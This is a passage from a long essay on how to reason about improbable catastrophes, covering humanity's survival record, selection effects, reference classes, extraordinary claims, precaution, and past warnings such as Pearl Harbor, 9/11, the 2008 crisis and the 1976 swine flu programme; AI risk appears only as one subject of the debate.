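where *p* is the probability that the claim is true, *d* the chance that the investigation would show this if it were, *B* the benefit of finding out and *c* the cost. If a $10 million study has a 50% chance of confirming a discovery worth $1 trillion, it is worth doing as long as the claim has at least a 1 in 50,000 chance of being true. Price asked his critics for much less when he suggested a threshold of 5%. Someone can think cold fusion is almost certainly an error and still support the study.

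This rule is too generous on its own. Anyone can lower the threshold by promising more, as the stranger could by offering a bigger pot of gold, so the promised benefit needs evidence too. There are also far more strange claims than people to study them, and Price admits he isn't sure how to let in the good ones without letting in too many others. The stakes are equally high for every warning of human extinction, so which to look into first depends on how probable each danger is and how easily someone could check it.

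Price had extinction in mind from the start. In 2012, when he was planning Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and others, he said that some of its subjects had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that was why the project mattered. They hoped Cambridge's reputation would make it safer for scientists to study such risks and find out which ones could be ignored.

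Taking AI risk seriously no longer does much harm to a researcher's reputation. Hinton and Bengio talk about it openly, and most respondents in Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An AI researcher who has studied the danger and still doubts it is now less likely to be protecting their reputation, so their doubt is better evidence than it would have been in 2012. Expressing doubt may even take some courage among colleagues who are mostly worried, so a lack of dissent there would be weak evidence that the danger is real.

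## When the lack of a precedent is evidence against a risk

Someone who doesn't find a catastrophe absurd may still doubt it because nothing like it has ever happened. Thomas Schelling described how this reasoning can go wrong in his 1962 foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, which the business blog SKMurphy (2018) quotes. He wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A danger they haven't seriously considered looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to consider it. This reasoning is circular, and no one ever estimates how likely the danger is. Schelling also noticed the opposite habit of worrying about a few dangers that are "familiar rather than likely".

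Martin Rees has made the same point about global catastrophes for years. In his lecture *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) called it an important maxim that the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable. His reason was that we have lived with the dangers of new technology too briefly to know whether we can survive them for long. A summary from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, which hosted the lecture, contrasts this with the millennia in which people have survived storms, earthquakes and pestilence. In *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity this century?*, Rees (2021) applied the maxim to Covid-19 and credited it to the forecaster Nate Silver, though Schelling had made the point half a century earlier. Covid-19 is an awkward example because pandemics are among the most familiar dangers.

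Still, many unfamiliar things really are improbable, and the lack of a precedent is stronger evidence of this the longer people have been exposed to the danger. A family that has lived beside a river for 300 years without a flood has good evidence that floods there are rare, while a family that moved in last year has almost none, though it hasn't seen a flood either. If the chance of a flood is *p* each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a yearly chance of 1 in 100, a single year without a flood is 99% likely, but 300 in a row are only about 5% likely.

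### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied this reasoning to our species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes such as asteroids, volcanoes and diseases carry a constant yearly risk of extinction *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

*e*^(−*μt*).

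A high enough *μ* would make our survival very surprising. To find the yearly risk at which people would have had only a 1 in 10 chance of lasting this long, we solve

*e*^(−200,000*μ*) = 0.1,

which gives *μ* = 2.303/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000. Replacing 0.1 with one in a million gives 13.8/200,000, or a little under 1 in 14,000. The same calculation gives lower limits if we count the survival of our ancestors too.

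| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives survival a 1 in 10 chance | Yearly risk that gives it a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| An older fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

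Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. These confidence levels depend on one's prior beliefs, because the calculation yields likelihood ratios. Someone who had thought a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 and a negligible risk equally plausible should now favour the negligible risk by ten to one, which leaves the higher risk with a 9% chance. For a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the ratio is a million to one, which would outweigh almost any prior belief.

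A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 1 in 870 per century, which is not reassuring, but other evidence suggests that the true figure is lower. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. For a typical mammal species, the highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year. That is well below the limits from our own species' record but slightly above the strictest limit in the table, 1 in 870,000, which comes from the two-million-year record of our genus. That record is harder to interpret because the genus survived while every species in it except ours died out.

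The calculation applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the calculation leaves out how ancient threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Rees gives the example of English villages in the 14th century, which kept functioning when the Black Death killed half their people. He thinks a modern society could break down once its hospitals overflowed, with far less than 1% of its people dead.

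The survival record still helps in such cases, because it shows how much modern conditions would have to add to the risk. If natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern life must have made the old risk at least 14 times greater, and perhaps 870 times. Anyone who claims this has to explain what could have made disease so much more dangerous, and whether medicine has offset any of the increase.

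### Short records

The same method is nearly useless for a new technology. Hundreds of millions of people have used AI chatbots over the past four years, and humanity has survived. But even if the yearly risk of extinction had been 10%, we would have had about a two in three chance of surviving this long. Lowering that chance to 1 in 10 would take a yearly risk of about 44%, which hardly anyone believes.

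When the record is short, people's conclusions depend mostly on what they believed beforehand. Suppose that a new technology either carries a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe or is perfectly safe. One person starts out 10% confident that it is dangerous, and another 0.1%. After four years without a catastrophe, they should be at 8.3% and 0.08%, about as far apart as before. After a hundred such years, the first person should be down to 0.07%. But a technology that changes quickly doesn't build up a record in this way, because years spent with earlier, weaker systems don't count as years with the systems people fear.

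Nuclear weapons are an intermediate case. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and in the 77 years since then no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. By the same method, a yearly risk of about 3% would have given us a 1 in 10 chance of such a record. This rules out the highest estimates of the risk, but not some lower ones that should still worry everyone. Rees compares the Cold War to Russian roulette with one or two bullets in the gun, which a player will probably survive but is foolish to play. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two.

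Where there is no record, researchers often resort to surveys. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 0.05% chance that a natural pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 2% chance that an engineered one would. The first figure comes to about 1 in 180,000 a year, which is consistent with the 200,000-year record but nearly five times the strictest limit from the genus. We have no comparable record to check the second figure against, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the survey's estimates highly subjective and unreliable.

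There can be a long record of evidence about a new technology's risks, however, if it reproduces something that already happens in nature. When physicists built powerful particle accelerators at Brookhaven and Geneva, some people worried that the collisions might turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter called strangelets, or even tear the fabric of space. Rees was among the physicists who pointed out that cosmic rays collide throughout the galaxy with much more energy than any accelerator can produce, and that space is still intact. Cosmic rays also strike dense stars, which have not turned into strangelets, and both kinds of collision have been happening for billions of years.

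### Records that only survivors can read

The evidence from other stars is better than evidence from the Earth, because if cosmic rays had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only survivors can examine the record. Suppose intelligent life can't evolve without ten million years free of large asteroid impacts. Every astronomer will then look back on ten million quiet years however common impacts are, so astronomers can't infer from those years that impacts are rare.

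In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom warned that such effects could make people underestimate the risk of extinction. If a species needs a long time to develop science, any species that can date fossils must already have survived for a long time, however dangerous its world is.

Philosophers disagree about how much a survivor can learn from surviving. In an example from John Leslie, fifty marksmen fire at a condemned man and all of them miss. He couldn't have observed any other result, but he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, since he would almost certainly have died if they had been trying to hit him. If human survival is like this, it is ordinary evidence that the risk is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recalculate their limits without relying on this argument. They accept, for the sake of argument, the objection that survivors could only have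 observed their own survival, and consider only the possible histories in which somebody lives to study the record.

In the simplest model, a species has the same small chance of developing science every year. Even if that chance is so small that science would normally take billions of years, the 1 in 87,000 limit rises only to about 1 in 50,000, and the 1 in 14,000 limit to about 1 in 12,000. In a very dangerous world, the few species that survive long enough to develop science are those that develop it early. If humans typically died out within 1,000 years, scientists would usually find that their species was only about 1,000 years old. Ours is at least 200,000 years old, which is strong evidence that we don't live in such a world.

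The objection is much stronger if science can't arrive early. Suppose it always takes exactly 195,000 years. Anyone able to study the record scientifically would then find at least that many years of survival in it, so only the last 5,000 years count as evidence. The upper limit on the annual risk rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200. Models in which science requires many steps, or in which its chance of arising increases steeply over time, come close to this result.

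Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such models implausible. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, they put humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million, though their own formula gives about 1 in 485 million. They argue that anyone who accepts that we were that lucky should also accept that science might have come early, which seems much less far-fetched. They add that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

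That evidence is only suggestive, because art is very different from fossil dating. Farming, which science probably requires, began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. The climate may therefore have influenced the date more than chance did, which would make a fixed delay less implausible than they suppose.

Evidence from other species is more convincing, because we would be here to study them whether or not they had survived. The eruption of the Toba volcano in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, the largest of the past two million years, may have brought humans close to extinction. If we survived only by luck, other great apes should show signs of a similar disaster. Genetic evidence suggests that most of their populations did not shrink sharply at the time, although those of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may have.

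For natural risks, the selection effect probably makes the historical record only slightly weaker as evidence. It matters even less for disasters that leave survivors. People would still be around to record a war or plague that killed a tenth of humanity, so the absence of such an event from recent history is ordinary evidence against the risk.

### Which past cases to count

When a danger is new, people often estimate its probability from a reference class of past cases. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander shows how much the estimate depends on which class they choose. One could argue that the risk from advanced AI is about 0%, because none of the hundred major inventions since agriculture killed everyone, or that it is about 100%, because about a dozen times a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one, which then wiped it out.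 Members of LessWrong call this kind of argument "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

Allowing for the small number of cases hardly helps. A traditional rule for estimating the chance of an event that has happened *s* times in *n* trials is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This gives about 1% for the inventions and 93% for the successor species. Someone who thinks AI is 90% likely to behave like other inventions and 10% likely to behave like a successor species should put the risk at about 10%, nearly all of it from the successor-species comparison. That figure depends very little on the past cases and mostly on the judgement that there is a 10% chance that AI resembles a new species, which people can argue about directly.

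Few inventions could have killed everyone, so we can learn little from the plough or the telephone about a machine that might act on its own. If we count only those that plausibly could have, we have very few cases, all recent. The list of species is a poor comparison too, because *Homo habilis* didn't design *Homo erectus*, and an ancestral species can disappear by evolving into its successor without anyone being killed. A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten objected that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but couldn't wipe out the mice around them. The commenter thought that human intelligence differs in kind from that of other animals, and saw no evidence that AI would make another such leap.

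Others count failed predictions of doom. Every prophecy that the world would end by a certain date has been wrong, but if one had been right, nobody would have been left to record it. The perfect record of failure is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. The number of failures is more informative, because it shows how readily people predict the end on poor grounds. A prediction of extinction should worry us very little unless the person making it has evidence that earlier prophets lacked.

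Failed predictions of smaller disasters don't have this problem, because plenty of people would have survived the disasters to confirm them. Rees recalls that in the 1970s the Club of Rome, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and others forecast environmental catastrophes, and that these forecasts "proved wide of the mark". Their failure is a fair reason to be more sceptical of similar forecasts. Rees says the dangers may only have been postponed, since the pressures on the environment are now much greater. That may be true, but if a failed forecast can always count as postponed, no forecast can ever be proved wrong. Someone who defends a forecast this way should offer a new date or name a sign to watch for.

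A reference class is useful if its members share whatever would cause the feared outcome. Someone who compares AI with earlier inventions has to argue that people will keep control of it as they did of the others, and someone who compares it with a new species has to argue that it will compete with us for things we need. A good argument for either claim would largely establish how risky AI is, and counting past cases would add little.

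### Extraordinary claims

Sceptics of existential risk often quote the rule, made famous by Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Thorstad uses it against high estimates of the risk from AI and engineered pandemics. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, Pierson and Gibert asked him what makes a claim extraordinary. He said he just meant that it was implausible, and that if people asked him why, "we're mostly back to priors".

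Read this way, the rule follows from probability theory. A claim with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 reaches even odds only with evidence that is 999 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. With a prior of 1 in 10, a ratio of 9 is enough. But the rule doesn't determine which prior to start with. A sceptic who says that AI risk is an extraordinary claim has assumed a low prior, and someone who disagrees about the prior has no reason to accept the higher standard of proof.

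People who warn of a danger sometimes make the opposite assumption, that catastrophe is the default, and leave others to find evidence of safety. They do this when they ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone.

Pierson and Gibert pressed Thorstad on this by noting that in 1750 it would have sounded extraordinary to say that people would walk on the Moon, that millions would fly, or that doctors would eradicate smallpox, and nobody could have produced much evidence for any of it. Thorstad agreed that implausible things happen. His interviewers had also pointed out that for each of these claims there would have been thousands of extraordinary ones that were false, so a person in 1750 would have been justified in doubting each of them, even though a few would turn out to be true.

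They also suggested that effective altruists deserved a hearing because they had worried about pandemics before Covid-19 and about AI before most people did. Thorstad replied that the movement had warned of pandemics and AI systems that could end humanity, and neither has happened. He added that, years earlier, Yudkowsky and others had wrongly feared that self-replicating nanotechnology would soon destroy the world. Thorstad is right that an ordinary pandemic doesn't confirm a prediction of human extinction. But the movement's early attention to pandemics and AI is some evidence that it can identify important dangers, even if it exaggerates their size.

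A low prior needs support, like any other belief. Humanity's survival record supports a low prior for natural extinction. A particular, detailed story about the future also warrants one, because many things would have to happen for it to come true. Neither reason is much help in judging the general claim that some new technology could end humanity within a century, so a sceptic who calls that claim extraordinary has to give another reason.

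### Uncertainty and safety

Some people accept that we can't assign a reliable probability to a new danger and conclude that we don't need to worry about it. Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy". In his parody, someone argues that we have no idea how the situation could go, so it will be fine.

He was replying to an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen, which The Free Press later republished. Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era had much idea of what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He recommends responding to predictions of extinction with "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He thinks that people who keep arguing about the distant future talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything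 might collapse than how it might hold together.

Alexander considers three ways this could be a sound argument. One is that things rarely kill all of humanity, so the risk must be low unless someone proves otherwise. He asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody has experience of such a thing, but it would be odd to infer that it was harmless.

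Another candidate is that there are so many possible futures that each must be unlikely. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, or they might have died long ago. If we list a hundred possibilities and they kill us in only one, we might put the chance of that at 1%. But inventing a hundred more harmless stories would lower it to 0.5% without making the ship any less dangerous. The last is that anything without proof has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when, he says, people relaxed because no studies had shown that the virus spread between humans.

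These are good answers, but Alexander's rule has a similar fault. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. As with Yudkowsky's "I don't know", the figure depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who asked separately whether the aliens would kill us, enslave us or ignore us would have to give each a 50% chance, which adds up to 150%. Alexander bases his own estimate of the risk from AI, 33%, on what he believes about AI, as he says one should.

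Cowen's case is also better than the parody. He considers the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that the long period of stability most Americans have known is ending anyway, so people who refuse to develop AI will face radical uncertainty too, and may get nothing in return. Alexander does not quote this answer. Cowen also supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

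This turns the argument into a comparison. If the chance of catastrophe were 5% with AI and 5% without it, the danger would be no reason to stop developing AI. But to know that the two risks are similar, one has to estimate both, which Cowen says nobody can do. If nobody can foresee the results of AI, nobody can foresee its benefits either, yet Cowen expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably and thinks AI may prolong American dominance.

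### When the safety argument might be wrong

Experts do sometimes estimate a risk and find it reassuringly small. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that such an estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Bob's formula for judging Alice's warning also applies to a reassurance. The risk is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*, where *r* is the chance that the safety argument is sound, *a* is the risk if it is sound, and *b* is the risk if it isn't.

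Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a 1 in 1 billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction if they have, the total risk is about 1 in 10 million. That is a hundred times the risk they calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

Good physicists sometimes miscalculate. Before the first atomic test in 1945, Hans Bethe and two colleagues correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. For the Brookhaven accelerator, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report risk estimates that ranged from 1 in 100,000 to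 1 in 50 million. These estimates differ by a factor of 500, so the precision of any one calculation doesn't matter much.

A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If the argument from the theory of particle collisions and the argument from cosmic rays each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If a safety argument does turn out to be flawed, we return to *b*, the probability of disaster we would assign without it. The flaw isn't itself evidence of danger, and someone who puts *b* at 1 in 10,000 should be able to justify that estimate.

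### Acting on a mere possibility

People can agree about how likely a danger is and still disagree about what to do. Rees imagines a congressional committee asking whether he claims there is less than a one in a billion chance that he is wrong to think an accelerator is safe. He would feel uncomfortable saying yes. But if asked whether the experiment might reveal a new source of energy for the world, he would also call that extremely unlikely. The decision depends on comparing the remote possibility of a disaster with the remote possibility of a great benefit, and he warns of "the hidden cost of saying no".

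The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that if the precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids every option, because regulation and inaction might cause serious harm too. People think it gives clear advice only because they notice some risks and overlook others. Sunstein still defended a narrower version of the principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The sociologist Frank Furedi went further, complaining that officials had stopped asking what was likely to go wrong and had begun asking what could possibly go wrong, since an anxious person can always think of something else that could.

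Neither objection refutes Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, who estimated a probability rather than replacing it with a possibility. But Furedi's complaint applies to anyone who uses their formula carelessly. If nobody has evidence about *b*, an alarmed person can choose a value that makes any experiment look too dangerous.

Precautions also have drawbacks besides their expense. The podcast description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) summarises Cowen's view that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power in response to a risk that is far from certain. A risk need not be certain to justify precautions, since people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. But the objection has force against measures that would be hard to reverse if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

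Thorstad illustrates the sacrifice with a rich foundation in the Great Depression that locks its granary while hungry people bang on the doors. The foundation says the grain is for future generations but can't say how it will help them. Pierson and Gibert replied that preventing the Second World War would have been worth a great deal of grain. Thorstad doubted that anyone planning in 1930 would have foreseen the war or known how to stop it, and thought wealthy Americans of the time might well have spent the money on eugenics.

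This objection is strong against spending heavily on a danger that nobody knows how to reduce, but much weaker against precautions that would also help with familiar problems. Thorstad himself thinks effective altruists are right to call for better pandemic preparation, which would save lives even if no pandemic could end humanity.

Asteroids show that a very small probability can be enough to act on. Nobody has ever seen one cause a global catastrophe, and Rees puts the chance that any of us will die this way at a few in a million. But astronomers know roughly how often large ones arrive, can track them years ahead, and have calculated that changing an asteroid's speed by a millimetre per second could be enough to make it miss. Rees multiplies the probability by the damage, as an insurer would, and concludes that reducing the risk is worth a billion dollars a year.

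## What became of warnings that were ridiculed

When astronomers asked governments to fund a search for asteroids that might hit Earth in the 1980s and 1990s, they complained of a "giggle factor", because officials and journalists found it hard to discuss impacts seriously. People who accuse sceptics of failing to imagine a risk often cite cases like this, in which a danger that sounded silly turned out to be real. To judge whether these cases support the charge, we need to know whether people had failed to imagine the danger or had imagined it and given it a low priority, and what became of the other warnings that were ridiculed.

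People could already picture an asteroid impact. Hollywood released a film about one, *Meteor*, in 1979, and a year later Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues published evidence that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs. Such films may have made the subject easier to laugh at. Evidence did more to change officials' minds, including the dark marks as large as the Earth that a comet's fragments left on Jupiter in July 1994. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and succeeded a few years late. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit.

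The astronomers were right that the danger was worth measuring, though none of the large asteroids they have found is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Ridicule delayed a cheap and useful investigation, but the delay did not lead to a catastrophe.

### Pearl Harbor

The congressional committee that investigated the December 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor said that with "greater imagination", someone should have concluded that the base was a likely target. Dower (2010), in *The Failure of Imagination*, quotes this verdict but also shows how much Americans had imagined. Navy planners had treated Japan as their main potential enemy in the Pacific since 1905, and officers at the Naval War College tested the plan for fighting it at least 127 times. The forces in Hawaii went on alert three times in 1941, and a "war warning" from Washington arrived ten days before the attack. In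 March 1941 the two commanders responsible for aircraft in Hawaii had even written that the most likely and most dangerous attack on the island would be launched by aircraft from carriers.

Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, explained his mistake to a lawyer over lunch during the hearings. Using a racial insult, he said he had never thought the Japanese could pull off such an attack so far from home. He had judged the attack unlikely because of a low opinion of Japan's abilities that the evidence contradicted. Japan was building more than twice as many military aircraft a month as the Americans estimated. Its Zero fighter had been in combat in China for over a year, and its average carrier pilot had more than 800 hours of flying experience.

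In *Pearl Harbor*, an essay for intelligence officers, Northridge blames many Americans' belief that the Japanese could copy but not invent, and that their eyesight was too poor for flying. According to one popular story, Japan had built its newest warships from stolen British plans, which the British had doctored so that the ships capsized at launch. Yet foreign observers in China had seen Japanese forces fight well. Anyone trying to correct Kimmel's estimate would have done better to send him those observers' reports than to urge him to use his imagination. In Arthur C. Clarke's terms, this was closer to a failure of nerve, since the facts were available and people didn't draw the right conclusion from them.

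Dower does find one real failure of imagination. Americans could not picture how the world looked from Tokyo, where leaders thought giving in to American demands would be "national suicide" and almost any risk was better. But that was a failure to understand another government's reasons, and it is hard to find an equivalent for an asteroid or a virus.

Northridge also tells of a professor with no secret information who said in a public lecture on 5 December 1941 that Japan would probably attack that weekend, and that the attack would almost certainly include a raid on Hawaii. That same weekend, a meeting of diplomats, officers and journalists on "Peace in the Pacific" agreed that there was little or no chance of American involvement in a war there. The professor's forecast was impressive, but to judge it we would need to know how many other speakers had predicted attacks on weekends when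 nothing happened. The Hearst newspapers had warned about Japan for 50 years and boasted of it in a 1945 advertisement, but they would have looked prophetic whenever a war began.

### September 11 and the problem of hindsight

The 9/11 Commission found failures of policy, capabilities and management as well as imagination. Here too, officials had imagined part of the danger. The Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight* describes an official intelligence estimate from July 1995 that predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and named civil aviation as a vulnerable target. In 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration wrote that Osama bin Laden's followers might attempt a suicide hijacking. They thought it unlikely, because hijackers who killed themselves could not bargain for the release of prisoners. That was a sensible inference from earlier hijackings, but the September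 11 hijackers did not want to bargain.

The judge Richard Posner thought the 9/11 Commission had blamed the system too readily. *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report* quotes a review in which he called the story of how the attacks surprised America "a product of hindsight". Missed opportunities are easy to find once we know what happened, and they can lead us to conclude too quickly that the intelligence agencies failed. The attackers may have been lucky or skilful, and nobody can protect an almost infinite number of targets.

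The 1995 estimate illustrates his point. Besides civil aviation, it listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street, power grids and places where crowds gather, such as sports arenas. A list that long is likely to include the next target, but readers can't tell from it which one to defend.

The Commission was aware of the problem. It quoted Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor whose book contained Schelling's warning about the unfamiliar, as saying that a signal is clear afterwards but beforehand is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". It also asked, rightly, whether its own insights would have meant much to officials at the time, but a study of one attack can't fully answer that. Suppose officials had received 500 equally alarming reports and only one was true. Investigators who began with the attack would quickly find the true one and wonder how anyone had missed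 it.

Critics can still fairly ask why officials neglected precautions such as stronger cockpit doors, even if nobody could have predicted the plot. Stronger doors would have made most kinds of hijacking harder, so officials could have justified them without knowing which report was true.

### The letter to the Queen

In November 2008, on a visit to the London School of Economics, Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had noticed the financial crisis coming. The British Academy sent her an answer the following July, signed by the economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy. They wrote that the failure to foresee the crisis had many causes but was principally "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" to understand the risks to the whole financial system.

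But the letter also said that many people had foreseen the crisis, though not its exact form, timing or ferocity. One of them was the economist Raghuram Rajan, who warned a conference of central bankers in 2005 that new kinds of finance might have made the world riskier. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, told the conference he found Rajan's premise "largely misguided".

The charge of a failure of imagination fits this case better than it fits Pearl Harbor. Banks employed thousands of people to manage risk, but most of them considered only whether their own bank could absorb its losses. Few asked what would happen if every bank tried to sell the same assets at once, and considering that would have changed their estimates.

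Even so, some of those who foresaw trouble had good reason to keep quiet or carry on as before, because a banker who stopped lending two years early would have lost business to competitors. False alarms were also common in finance. The economist Paul Samuelson joked in 1966 that the stock market had predicted nine of the last five recessions.

### Alarms that came to nothing

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich declared that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs." The decade's famines, including those in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, were terrible but not on that scale, and the world's population has since more than doubled.

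Ehrlich's forecast was wrong, partly because of new varieties of wheat and rice. Their success counts against him, even if people prevented the disaster, because he had said that no programme could work in time. His book sold millions of copies and he was a regular guest on American television, so he was not universally ridiculed.

"Grey goo" is harder to judge. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that microscopic machines able to copy themselves might escape and consume the living world. Nobody has built such machines, so the world's survival is almost no evidence of what they would do. The fear has weakened mainly because of arguments about the technology. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that the machines were impossible, which Drexler disputed. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that a factory making things from molecules wouldn't need machines that could roam and copy themselves.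 If so, an accidental release is unlikely, although someone might still build such machines on purpose.

Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up in 2008, two men sued in Hawaii to stop it. They feared it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once. Two physicists, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, considered what would happen if it didn't.

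The cosmic-ray argument used against strangelets doesn't fully cover black holes, because one made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If such black holes could destroy the Earth soon enough to matter, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can see very old ones. This is stronger evidence against the fear than the collider's years of safe operation, since a black hole might grow slowly at first.

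People sometimes avert a disaster by heeding a warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The chairman of DuPont, a leading manufacturer of these gases, reportedly called the theory "a science fiction tale". In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. The evidence that the cuts prevented a disaster is strong, because scientists measured the damage as it began, knew its cause, and later saw ozone levels stop falling.

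The evidence is weaker for the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail in January 2000 because many stored only the last two digits of the year. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. But little went wrong in Italy or Russia either, which had spent far less. Some of the repairs were certainly necessary, and countries that did little could use software that others had fixed, so the comparison doesn't show that the whole effort was wasted.

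### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation often say that governments waste money on imaginary dangers. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which someone had made this complaint about a health or environmental danger. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the danger and scientists had later shown, with "high confidence", that it did not exist.

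| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | The ozone layer |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government had acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk might have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
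| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three genuine false alarms were about the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, and a disease of American maize. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments ignored.

The review is good evidence that critics are too quick to call an alarm false, but it can't be used to estimate how often alarms in general are false. Hansen and Tickner started with complaints about false alarms, most of them from a few books and articles, rather than a random sample of all warnings. They also had no matching count of ignored dangers.

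Hansen and Tickner's definitions also keep the number of false alarms low. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents, but it doesn't count because no government withdrew the vaccine. The definitions would exclude an alarm that people laughed at and forgot for the same reason. They also don't count an alarm as false if the evidence was disputed. Only 4 of the 88 cases, about 5%, qualify. If all 32 disputed dangers turned out to be harmless, and we also counted the 11 on which no government had acted, the total would be 47, or 53%. We couldn't infer much from either figure about warnings of human extinction, which are not in the sample.

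Hansen and Tickner suspect that some complaints of overregulation come from companies protecting their products. They cite evidence that some firms recruit scientists and media experts to deny a hazard whether or not it is real, which makes those denials useless for judging the hazard.

The swine flu case is the most useful of the four, because hardly anyone ridiculed the warning. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and popular theories about the timing of epidemics suggested that one was due. President Ford's advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people got the vaccine.

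The epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government stopped the programme and faced more than 4,100 lawsuits.

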